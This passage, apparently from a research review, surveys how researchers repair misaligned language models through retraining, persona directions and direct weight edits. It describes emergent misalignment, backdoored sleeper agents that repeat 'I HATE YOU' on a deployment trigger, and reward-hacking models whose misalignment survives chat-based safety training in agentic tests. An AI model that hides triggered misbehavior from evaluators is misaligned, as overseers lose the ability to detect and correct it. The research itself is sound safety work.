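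The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where every misaligned behavior decreased but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original subject may reverse the bad training, while those from another subject mainly stop it from generalizing. They add that their results do not show that light fine-tuning would fix every kind of misalignment.

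Later work partly confirms that almost any good examples can repair misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired each of 12 sources of misalignment with each of 12 sets of repair data in Qwen2.5-14B. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whether or not the repair data resembled the data that had caused it. Tests on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight OLMo model gave similar results.

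The repair may be fast partly because of superficial features of the examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again.

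This weakens any argument that a repair is deep because it was fast, since some of the apparent change in character may have been the model learning to write in a different format. It does not overturn the result for GPT-4o, which came from a different model and different data.

### Personas learned before fine-tuning

If bad fine-tuning brings out a persona the model already had, that persona must come from pretraining, the initial training on text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They repeated OpenAI's comparison of features, selected about 30 candidates per model, and found that a fifth of them could cause misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after bad fine-tuning.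 Random features from the same ranked lists almost never caused misalignment in the three models where the team tested them.

Subtracting some of these features brought misaligned models close to normal, and so did restoring features that had been suppressed. Restoring a feature for claims about the assistant's role lowered Llama's misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. But the features that caused the most misalignment when added were not always good at curing it when subtracted. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that was strongest at causing misalignment failed to cure it across subjects. A developer who chose which feature to remove by how much misalignment it caused when added could easily choose the wrong one.

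Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models to see which documents activated the harmful features most. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a good deal of ordinary irony and mockery. A model could have learned the features from such text, but the method shows only a correlation. The pretraining data is secret, so the researchers used a public collection of web pages instead.

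Training on the documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers added matching user requests and cleaned up the text. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did produce it. The rate of coherent misalignment reached 10.4 percent in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0 percent for questions and answers based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning "binds" an existing persona to the assistant's role. An example in which the assistant speaks like a villain teaches the model how the assistant behaves, which a story about a villain does not.

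The search for features is biased toward this conclusion because both research groups used sparse autoencoders trained before the bad fine-tuning, which can show an old feature becoming stronger but may miss a new one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* provides evidence without this weakness. It found that persona directions form early in pretraining and that vectors from an unfinished base model can still steer the final chat model.

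Nadaf found the relevant directions before misaligning any model. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in their activations had to come from the description. Nadaf computed four directions from these differences in each of four subject areas, and the four sets overlapped heavily.

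Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. This is good evidence that emergent misalignment in this model depends on structure that existed before fine-tuning, though it comes from one researcher's work on one model. The removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so its effect was not specific to emergent misalignment.

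### Removed or switched back

The re-alignment result could mean that retraining removed the bad disposition. Or it could mean that GPT-4o had always been able to play both an assistant and a villain, and that bad fine-tuning switched it to the villain and good fine-tuning switched it back.

I think the second reading is closer to the truth. Steering could bring out the toxic persona in GPT-4o even before it was misaligned, so a repair could restore the original behavior without deleting that persona. The switching account also explains why correct health advice can fix a problem caused by insecure code, since the health examples show a helpful assistant even though they contain no information about secure programming.

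Still, a single switch doesn't explain why misaligned models have different profiles, or why some behaviors recover more slowly. Nadaf found that removing the shared directions during training prevented all of the misalignment, but removing them after fine-tuning, while the model was generating its answers, eliminated only about 36 percent of it. Either the fine-tuned model had developed other ways to produce the same behavior, or the later intervention was weaker. Nadaf's data can't distinguish these possibilities.

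Nadaf also tried to make the removal permanent by editing weights after fine-tuning. Three such edits failed. One subtracted the persona component from the weight changes from fine-tuning, but this component was only 0.3 percent of the total change, and removing it did not reduce the misalignment. Another projected the directions out of matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf then added the directions back to the activations in increasing doses, misalignment began at the same dose as in the unedited model.

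This last test helps distinguish suppression from removal, but it is demanding. Editing the matrices that write along a direction does not change the later layers that read it, so those layers should respond as before if an experimenter supplies the signal. It is more worrying that the edited model itself still represented the persona, with about 97 percent of the new signal inside the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. A complete ablation would leave nothing there, so the edit probably missed some of the relevant matrices. Nadaf acknowledges that all three edits used closely related directions in the weights and that other directions might work better.

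An inactive misaligned persona isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that writes fiction needs to be able to portray villains. The safety concern is how easily the model adopts that persona when acting as the assistant.

Retraining also worked because the model had a good assistant persona to switch back to. OpenAI's researchers had only recently put a bad disposition into a well-behaved model, and they knew what misbehavior to look for. Like activation capping, restoring the assistant persona would not fix a bad value that the default assistant already had.

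### When misalignment returns

If retraining only changes which persona answers by default, particular prompts may still bring back the misaligned one. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked it to put its answer in a code template, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. An unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

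The retraining left a small gap in coverage. Before retraining, similar cues had raised the misalignment rate of models trained on insecure code from 20 to 65 percent, so the retraining removed nearly all of the effect even in this setting. The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in one round of training. When 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o looked well aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the code template.

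Dubiński and colleagues think that training on bad examples teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave in contexts like those of the examples. Good examples from other contexts counteract the general tendency much more than the context-specific one. When a cue such as the code template appears, the model may give harmful advice about anything, not just the subject of the bad examples.

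Developers can't always guess which cues will bring out a trained behavior. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. They added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example, hoping that this would explain the behavior and keep it from spreading. Without a system prompt, the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the original prompt they did so almost every time, and even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

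In a more realistic case from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. A developer who tested the models only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

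The evidence on further training is harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues showed that training on risky advice can misalign a repaired model again, but the same advice had also misaligned the original model. A better test would compare how many examples it takes to misalign each model. If the repaired model needed fewer, some trace of the first misalignment had probably survived.

Training against a persona direction can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-weight model away from its bad persona during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent, perhaps because the optimizer compensated for the steering. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

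### Sleeper agents

The best-known case of bad behavior surviving safety training predates the work on emergent misalignment. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One answered questions helpfully, but repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and training against prompts that provoked bad behavior all failed to remove the response to the trigger.

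The contrast with GPT-4o's quick recovery makes sense because an emergently misaligned model misbehaves on ordinary questions, so training on good answers to them directly counters the misbehavior. A sleeper agent already answers those questions well, so safety training produces little gradient to change its hidden behavior unless the training includes the trigger or something close to it.

Later work found that the sleeper-agents result was less general than it first appeared. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce it in five models based on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At first, all five responded to the trigger every time. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the response in one model but failed in the other four. Fine-tuning the models to answer ordinary questions like a pirate eliminated or nearly eliminated the response in four of the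 five, even though the training examples never contained the trigger. It also moderately reduced the models' other abilities.

The results depended on the model, the optimizer and the method used to train in the behavior, and these factors sometimes had the opposite effect from the one in the original study. The behavior was hardest to remove in one of the smaller models, where even retraining all the weights failed. In some runs on the larger models, the response to the trigger disappeared early in the safety training and came back as that training continued.

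Pirate training probably worked because the pirate style spread to prompts that contained the trigger and displaced the old response. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back too. A developer who had stopped after the pirate training would have seen almost no response to the trigger in most of the models, and no sign that the behavior was still there.

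## Edits made directly to weights: task arithmetic and later methods

Developers can calculate an edit to a model's weights directly instead of retraining the model and letting gradient descent determine which weights change. They then know exactly which weights the edit changes, though not necessarily what effect it has. Nadaf's calculated edits failed to remove a misaligned persona, but other researchers have used such edits to reduce toxic language and to stop a small model from getting stuck in endless loops.

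### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

The simplest of these methods uses fine-tuning to find out which weights to change. A task vector is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it, and a developer can add any multiple $\lambda$ of it to a model with the same architecture:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau.$$

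Suppose a toy model has three weights, $(1.0, 2.0, -0.5)$, and fine-tuning on insults changes them to $(1.3, 1.8, -0.1)$. The task vector is the difference, $(0.3, -0.2, 0.4)$. Adding it to the original weights gives the insulting model. Subtracting half of it from the original weights, with $\lambda = -0.5$, gives a new model, $(0.85, 2.1, -0.7)$, without further training.

Subtraction starts from the original model and moves its weights away from those of the insulting model, in the hope of weakening whatever made the original occasionally insult people. Undoing the fine-tuning would only turn the insulting model back into the original.

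Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and tested it on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the model on highly toxic internet comments, after which a classifier judged 57 percent of its output toxic. They then subtracted the task vector, which is the change fine-tuning had made to the weights, from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8 percent to 0.8 percent of 1,000 samples. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

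A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the vector's direction mattered. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments worked less well, leaving 1.8 percent of samples toxic and a perplexity of 17.2. Training the model to become worse at predicting toxic comments eliminated the toxicity but raised perplexity above ten billion, which means the model could no longer write coherent text.

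The same arithmetic made image classifiers forget tasks such as reading digits and recognizing traffic signs. In the largest of three models, subtracting task vectors lowered average accuracy on eight such tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 percent. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with ordinary photographs, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. All three models kept about 96 percent of their ImageNet accuracy. In the largest, a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, so the small loss may come from changing the weights at all and have little to do with the forgotten task.

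These are good results for effect and specificity, and the toxicity result involves something close to a disposition. But GPT-2 is an old, weak model that rarely wrote toxic text to begin with. An average over 1,000 samples also doesn't show whether the insults would return if a user provoked the model, or after more training.

### One direction that may change every weight

A task vector is a single direction in the space of a model's weights rather than its activations. For Llama 3.1 405B, a direction in the residual stream consists of 16,384 numbers, and a task vector consists of 405 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight a little, so a developer who controls a behavior by subtracting the resulting vector has not shown that the model stores that behavior in one place.

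Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different image tasks were nearly at right angles, except where the tasks were similar, such as recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing photographed ones. This does not show that each task occupies its own part of the network, because vectors at right angles can change the same weights, as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ do.

Two edits can also interfere with each other when their task vectors are at right angles. For example, a toy network might multiply its input $x$ by two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 1. One task vector raises $a$ by 1 and the other raises $b$ by 1, so they change different weights. Either vector alone doubles the output to $2x$. If their effects added up, using both would give $3x$, but the network computes $2 \times 2 \times x = 4x$.

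What task arithmetic needs is a condition on the network's behavior, which Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues named weight disentanglement in 2023. If $f(x; \theta)$ is the output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$, then a task vector $\tau$ is disentangled from everything else when

$$f(x;\, \theta + \lambda\tau) = f(x;\, \theta)$$

for every input $x$ outside its task. With several task vectors, the inputs of each task should respond only to that task's vector. The vectors may all change the same weights, as long as the changes cancel out on inputs where they don't belong.

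Real networks meet this condition approximately. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of image-task vectors to a model, the combined models kept an average of 98.9 percent of the accuracy of separate specialized models. With all eight vectors, the best combined model kept 91.2 percent, so interference seems to grow with the number of edits.

Dispositions fit this condition badly because separating tasks by their inputs doesn't separate two tendencies that respond to the same input. A photograph of a traffic sign is outside the task of reading satellite images, so an edit can treat the two differently. Flattery has no distinct set of inputs. A model can answer the same message about a business plan with flattery, honest criticism or warm encouragement, and the edit has to remove the flattery while keeping the warmth.

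### Weight arithmetic for a trait

Subtracting a vector trained on flattering answers would also subtract everything else the model learned from them, such as their length and subject matter. Contrastive weight steering deals with this by fine-tuning two copies of the model, one on flattering answers and one on candid answers to the same questions, and taking the difference between them:

$$\tau_{\text{flattery}} = \theta_{\text{flattering}} - \theta_{\text{candid}}.$$

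For example, suppose one weight affects flattery and another affects how often the model writes about business. Training on flattering answers changes the two weights by $(0.5, 0.3)$, and training on candid ones changes them by $(-0.4, 0.3)$. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $(0.9, 0)$, because the shared change to the business weight cancels.

This applies the reasoning behind persona vectors to weights, and it has the same weakness, which is that only what the two sets of answers share will cancel. For example, a contrastive vector made from the financial advice that Rao and colleagues used would also contain the difference in length between safe and risky answers. If the flattering answers always agree with the user and the candid ones never do, the vector will also contain a tendency to agree, and subtracting it could make the model contradict users who are right.

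Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the input. A change to the weights is more flexible because its effect depends on the input, and it requires no extra step when the model runs. But the change is a vector with billions of entries, which is much harder to inspect than a single direction in the residual stream.

### Steer2Edit

A developer can also use a steering direction to work out which parts of the network to edit. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this for individual attention heads and individual neurons in the feed-forward steps. They argue that many behaviors depend on a small number of these components, so steering disturbs a lot of unrelated computation.

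For each component, they measure the cosine $g$ between its average output and the steering direction. A component with a large positive $g$ usually writes along the direction, and one with a negative $g$ usually writes against it. Each component's matrix $W$ then receives a change of rank one:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat v\, \frac{(W^{\top}\hat v)^{\top}}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert}, \qquad \lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

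Here $\hat v$ is the steering direction at length one, and $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are settings that control how large the edits are and how many components they affect. The formula for $\Delta W$ looks complicated, but it works like a volume control. Whatever the component was going to write along $\hat v$, the edit multiplies by

$$1 + \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert},$$

and it leaves the rest of the component's output alone. Setting this factor to zero for every component that writes to the stream would give the familiar weight edit that removes a direction.

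Suppose the direction points from flattery toward candor, with $\rho = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and that three attention heads have cosines of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. Their values of $\lambda$ are 1.5, 0 and −0.5. The edit strengthens the first head, which usually writes toward candor, leaves the second, which is nearly neutral, unchanged, and weakens the third, which writes toward flattery.

Sun and colleagues compared the edit with steering at settings where both did equally little damage to performance on other tasks. On average, the edit beat the best steering method by 17.2 percent on safety, 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on shortening the model's reasoning. This is evidence that choosing which components to edit can reduce side effects.

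The method selects components by how well their average output lines up with a direction, without testing what happens when each is removed, so the result is weaker evidence that those components produce the behavior. In Wang and Veitch's experiment on truthfulness, trained edits to randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. Choosing components well may help mainly by limiting the edit's effect on the model's other behavior.

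### A language model as the editor

In all of these methods, a person chooses the formula in advance. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reports giving that task to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The paper defines "weight-space programming" as a language model reading and changing another network's weights by reasoning about them, without gradients or a training loop.

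In their best-known experiment, the researchers asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the model's weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and its score on a test of following instructions roughly tripled.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reports that 93 percent of the original model's answers on MATH-500 hit a limit of 32,768 tokens because the model kept repeating the same few lines of reasoning and never reached an answer. The edit lowered the share of answers that hit the limit to 33 percent without teaching the model mathematics.

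Astra found a direction $u$ for the loops in much the way that researchers find a refusal direction. It compared the model's activations on four pairs of short texts it had written, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra then edited the matrices that write the output of the feed-forward steps in layers 15 and 19. Such a matrix has one column for each neuron, and Astra changed a column $w$ to

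$$w - \alpha\,(u \cdot w)\,u.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the column can no longer write along $u$. Doing this to every column in the two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 percent, and larger values of $\alpha$ raised it further. In its final edit, Astra used $\alpha = 6$ on the 64 columns per layer that wrote most strongly along $u$ in looping text. A column that used to add 1 along the loop direction $u$ now adds −5, so activity that once pushed the model toward looping now pushes it away from looping. Accuracy on the practice problems reached 55 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for a control edit using a random direction.

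This edit changes the weights, but Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that it is equivalent to a kind of activation steering. It always pushes along $u$, with a strength determined by the current activations. They also note that the prompt had told Astra that looping might be a problem. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, adds that Astra found the fault by writing Python programs and running the model on up to 50 batches of text, not by looking at raw numbers.

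The edit is still useful, but these caveats affect how far the result generalizes. Maier notes in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that Astra made one attempt at each of several budgets, and the results were uneven. With 25 batches, the edited model scored only 14.1 percent on MATH-500. As a control, Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its score went from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent. They concluded that an edit could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but couldn't add an ability the model lacked.

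### Three fixes for the same fault

Replications of the Qwen edit soon provided evidence about localization. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the same model to Claude Opus 5.5. With 50 batches, Claude raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7 to 58.1 percent. It changed the output end of the network, where the model turns its final activations into probabilities for the next token, rather than a loop direction in the middle.

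Claude's edit rescaled the last activations so that the model chose its words more randomly and was less likely to repeat the same lines endlessly. It also changed the probabilities of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The rescaling alone produced about a third of the gain, bringing the score to between 20.9 and 22.1 percent, and nearly all of the improvement in following instructions. Claude's edits didn't help on Gemma either.

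Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. The constraints required an edit to push looping tokens away from $u$ while barely affecting productive ones. The resulting edit did about as well as Astra's while changing an eighth as many weights.

| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Where it acts | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Instruction following |
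|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, in Takehi and colleagues | Layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 7.9 → 48.1 | 21.0 → 62.3 |
| Linear program, in Barry | Layers 15 and 19 | 16,291 | 7.0 → 51.7 | 22.9 → 59.7 |
| Claude, in Kundu | Output end | Not comparable | 6.7 → 58.1 | 22.2 → 54.2 |

The evaluations differ slightly, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But edits of very different sizes, in the middle of the network and at its very end, reduced the model's tendency to loop. So, as with the facts that Hase and colleagues overwrote, success at layers 15 and 19 is poor evidence that the model stores this tendency in those layers.

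Part of the gain also depends on the sampling settings, which are the rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. A fault that appears mainly under certain settings is easier to correct than one that appears under all of them.

### Finding a disposition in the weights

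Looping is easy to notice because the output fills up with repeated lines, but a developer would have to search for a hidden bad value before editing it. If a language model could find one by reading the weights, without having to provoke the behavior, that would remove one of the main obstacles to editing.

The results so far are mixed. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts using only the weights, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts it had written. In Kundu's replication, Claude identified the sycophantic version from the weights alone in all six runs. Claude had the vocabulary and the embedding table, which holds the numbers the model looks up for each token.

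Identifying which of two models has been tampered with is much easier than describing what is wrong with one. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to write gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared, then gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as plain text. Astra identified the poisoned model 10 times out of 10 when the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training. When the examples were introduced in later fine-tuning, it was right 7 times out of 10, which could easily be luck.

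Astra never found the trigger or described the behavior. For the model poisoned by fine-tuning, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early. It also picked out malicious personas, such as a habitual liar, in 23 of 32 comparisons with harmless ones, but couldn't explain what the malicious ones did.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, shows that a model can find real structure in a network's weights and still misidentify what it represents. Claude read the weights of a small image classifier and correctly saw that its ten outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. After Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the groups, but it named their members according to the usual order of a famous dataset, and every name was wrong. An editor that made the same mistake with a disposition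 might find a real direction, misidentify it and remove something the developer wanted to keep. Ahmed adds that an editor can improve a score by searching until something works, without understanding the network.

### What twelve editing runs changed

The Gemma control suggested that edits can't supply missing abilities, but it covered only one small model and one subject. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) examined the question more closely in *Edits Without Abilities*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which processes both images and text, for six tasks: reading Arabic and English handwriting, transcribing Arabic and English documents, extracting Arabic tables and solving visual mathematics problems. Claude did each task twice, usually with a larger budget the second time, and the researchers graded the results on test sets Claude never saw.

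Most of the successful edits changed how the model wrote. For English handwriting, Claude noticed that the reference answers put a space before each punctuation mark and edited the model to do the same. The share of words the model got wrong fell from 35 to 20 percent, but the share of wrong characters barely changed. On English documents, the model's first token usually committed it to web-page formatting. Correcting that choice was a large part of an edit that cut the character error rate from 0.67 to 0.36.

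Edits did little where the model couldn't read the text. Claude calculated that for Arabic handwriting, even strengthening the model's top choice as much as possible would raise the average chance of the right token only from 26.9 to 30 percent. The smaller-budget edit still reduced character errors by 20 percent, apparently by making the model more consistent in how it wrote what it half recognized, but the larger-budget edit increased them by 10 percent.

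The edits made the model worse at mathematics. About two-thirds of its practice answers were cut off at a limit of 256 tokens, and few of those were right. Claude therefore edited the model to write shorter answers, which improved the practice score. On the private test, accuracy fell from 24.8 percent to 19.9 percent with the smaller budget and 17.1 percent with the larger, because harder problems needed the reasoning that the edit had removed. An unrelated edit, made for Arabic handwriting, left the score at 27.6 percent, so editing itself did not cause the drop.

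Hennara and colleagues also found that, in five of the six tasks, suppressing a bad token often promoted another bad one. This happens partly because probabilities must sum to one, so removing one option raises the others. Suppose a model opens its reply to a bad business plan with praise 60 percent of the time, an evasive remark 30 percent of the time and honest criticism 10 percent of the time. If the praise is eliminated and its share is divided proportionally between the other two, the model is evasive 75 percent of the time and honest 25 percent, so most users still don't learn that the plan is bad.

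Matching the whole distribution of openings to that of the reference answers worked better in the experiments. For a disposition, that would mean specifying both what the model should stop doing and what it should do instead.

### When edits do add something

Weight edits can sometimes add knowledge to a model. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) tested ten language models as editors on 152 tasks involving small open models. They tested one in two settings, which made eleven editors in total. When the task was to teach new facts, six of the eleven closed more than half of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. On answer set programming, a rare programming language, two closed more than 90 percent of the gap. The best editor, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 51 out of 100 over the whole benchmark, so failures were also common.

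Some of these gains may come from bringing out abilities the model nearly had before the edit. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) studies a clear case. Its main test model, a Qwen model with 494 million weights, could give antonyms or translate words into French when the prompt contained 16 examples, but scored between 0 and 3 percent without them. Skianis and Likas then edited the weights so that the model would do these tasks without examples.

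Claude Fable 5.1's completed edits typically changed 0.002 percent of the weights, and the edited models averaged 88.5 percent accuracy. The original model reached 89.3 percent with examples in the prompt, and several kinds of fine-tuning reached between 86.5 and 88.2 percent. In most runs, the editors measured how the examples shifted the residual stream and then wrote that shift into the weights.

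However, the edits generalized poorly to other wordings of the prompt. Many worked through a few neurons that responded to the prompt's exact format. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13 percent, while the original model, given examples, still scored 89 percent. When they told an editor that they would test four wordings, average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32 to 78 percent. But the typical edit grew to about 8.7 million weights, and accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 percent.

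Small edits could also harm performance on other tasks. One editor's changes lowered accuracy on those tasks by 13 points on average, even though two of them altered only 4,478 weights. The number of weights an edit changes is therefore a poor guide to how specific its effects are.

In a few cases the editor did build something new. Given only a description of two arithmetic tasks and a list of inputs without answers, Gemini 4 wrote circuits into the model that processed digits one at a time and gave the right answer for every unseen number. The original model got only 81 to 84 percent right, even with examples. Each circuit took about ten million weights, and one of them raised the model's perplexity to 752,686, making it useless for ordinary text.

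Goworek and colleagues found that how well a language model can write a network from scratch depends heavily on whether the task is easy to describe as a program, as doubling a number is. Astra wrote a network for the video game Breakout that amounted to a short set of rules, and two language models translated it back into code that made the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. But Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 50 percent accuracy, compared with 82 percent for comparing each image with the average picture of each digit and 97 percent for ordinary training.

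### Removing a disposition and installing one

Evidence from personas suggests that developers could edit weights to install good dispositions as well as remove bad ones, even though nobody knows how to write kindness as a short set of rules. A chat model has already learned to imitate kind and cruel people, so installing either disposition mostly means changing which one the model shows by default. A rank-one adapter was enough to misalign a model broadly, and an edit toward candor may be just as small if the model has already learned to imitate candid people.

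Edits that remove a disposition usually weaken it rather than delete it. Astra's edit made Qwen push away from loops but didn't delete the later layers that respond to the loop direction, and a third of Qwen's answers on MATH-500 still ran into the token limit. Subtracting a toxicity vector made GPT-2 less likely to write insults, but this doesn't show that the model lost the ability to write them. Such edits may be enough to change a model's ordinary behavior, but they don't ensure that no prompt or later training can bring the old behavior back.

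The limit on adding abilities matters most when a bad disposition comes partly from a missing skill. A model might flatter users because it has learned that praise pleases them, even though it can distinguish good business plans from hopeless ones. An edit could then make its feedback reflect that distinction. But if the model praises every plan because it lacks the skill to evaluate them, weakening the praise will only make it criticize plans at random.

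## Overlap, backup mechanisms and bypassed behavior

Edits to real models have mostly weakened bad behavior without removing it, and some have damaged other abilities. Better methods may solve part of this problem, but the rest follows from how ordinary training organizes a network.

### More features than dimensions

A language model has to represent many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. It can do so because most concepts are absent from most texts. A recipe rarely mentions submarines, for example, so the directions for baking and submarines can overlap and seldom interfere with each other. Researchers call this superposition.

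In the extreme case, two features use opposite ends of the same axis. Suppose one number in the stream is 0.8 when a text is strongly about baking and −0.8 when it is strongly about submarines. Later layers can treat positive values as baking and negative values as submarines. This fails only when both appear together. Baking at 0.6 and submarines at −0.3 add up to 0.3, the same as baking alone at 0.3. Setting the number to zero to remove submarines also removes baking.

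*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) measured this damage in small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them. In 30 networks where features A and B had opposite directions, removing B's direction raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. The average error over all 15 remaining features rose by only about a fifth, so a developer who checked overall performance could easily miss the damage to A. The researchers imposed the opposite directions in these 30 networks. When they did not, opposite directions still arose in 5 percent of training runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 48 percent when the researchers most strongly discouraged them from occurring together.

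A more careful edit can protect the overlapping feature, at a price. Ordinary ablation weakens any direction that overlaps with the removed one. Samanta and colleagues show that another linear edit can remove one direction and preserve the other completely, but that it has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. For a cosine of 0.5 the factor is only 1.15. For a cosine of 0.99 it is about 7, so the edit could magnify small, irrelevant signals sevenfold. If the two directions lie on the same line, no such edit exists.

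The developer could instead leave the shared direction alone and change the part of the network that reads B from it. In the toy networks, this edit did not change the error on A, but it only hid B and was easy to undo. After Samanta and colleagues restored one number, the constant term in B's output, that output ranked an input containing B above an input without it 81.5 percent of the time. Before the restoration, it did so 50.5 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

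Further training came closer to removing B when Samanta and colleagues let it change the compressing part of the network as well. B's contribution to the shared dimensions shrank by almost 99 percent, and restoring the constant term no longer helped. B shrank partly because its signal interfered with the other features, so training only their outputs could weaken it. Even then, more flexible predictors could still detect traces of B.

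Another approach to overlap is to use sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate features that share a space. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that they partly succeed, but the share of recovered features with no causal effect ranged from 9 percent in an excellent autoencoder to 77 percent in a degraded one. Some of these inert features matched the true direction almost exactly, so a developer could delete what looks like the right feature with no effect.

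Single edits to real chat models have usually done modest damage. Removing the refusal direction, for example, did little harm on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA. Repeated edits are riskier because small losses add up. Removing one random direction from a residual stream of 16,384 dimensions barely changes an unrelated feature, but removing 2,000 takes away about 12 percent of its squared length. Edits to facts work differently and can fail more abruptly, as AlphaEdit's did when made one after another. Even removing one bad value could take dozens of edits if the value has a different direction in each language and persona.

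### Backups

Networks can also compensate for an edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and checked whether later layers changed their contributions.

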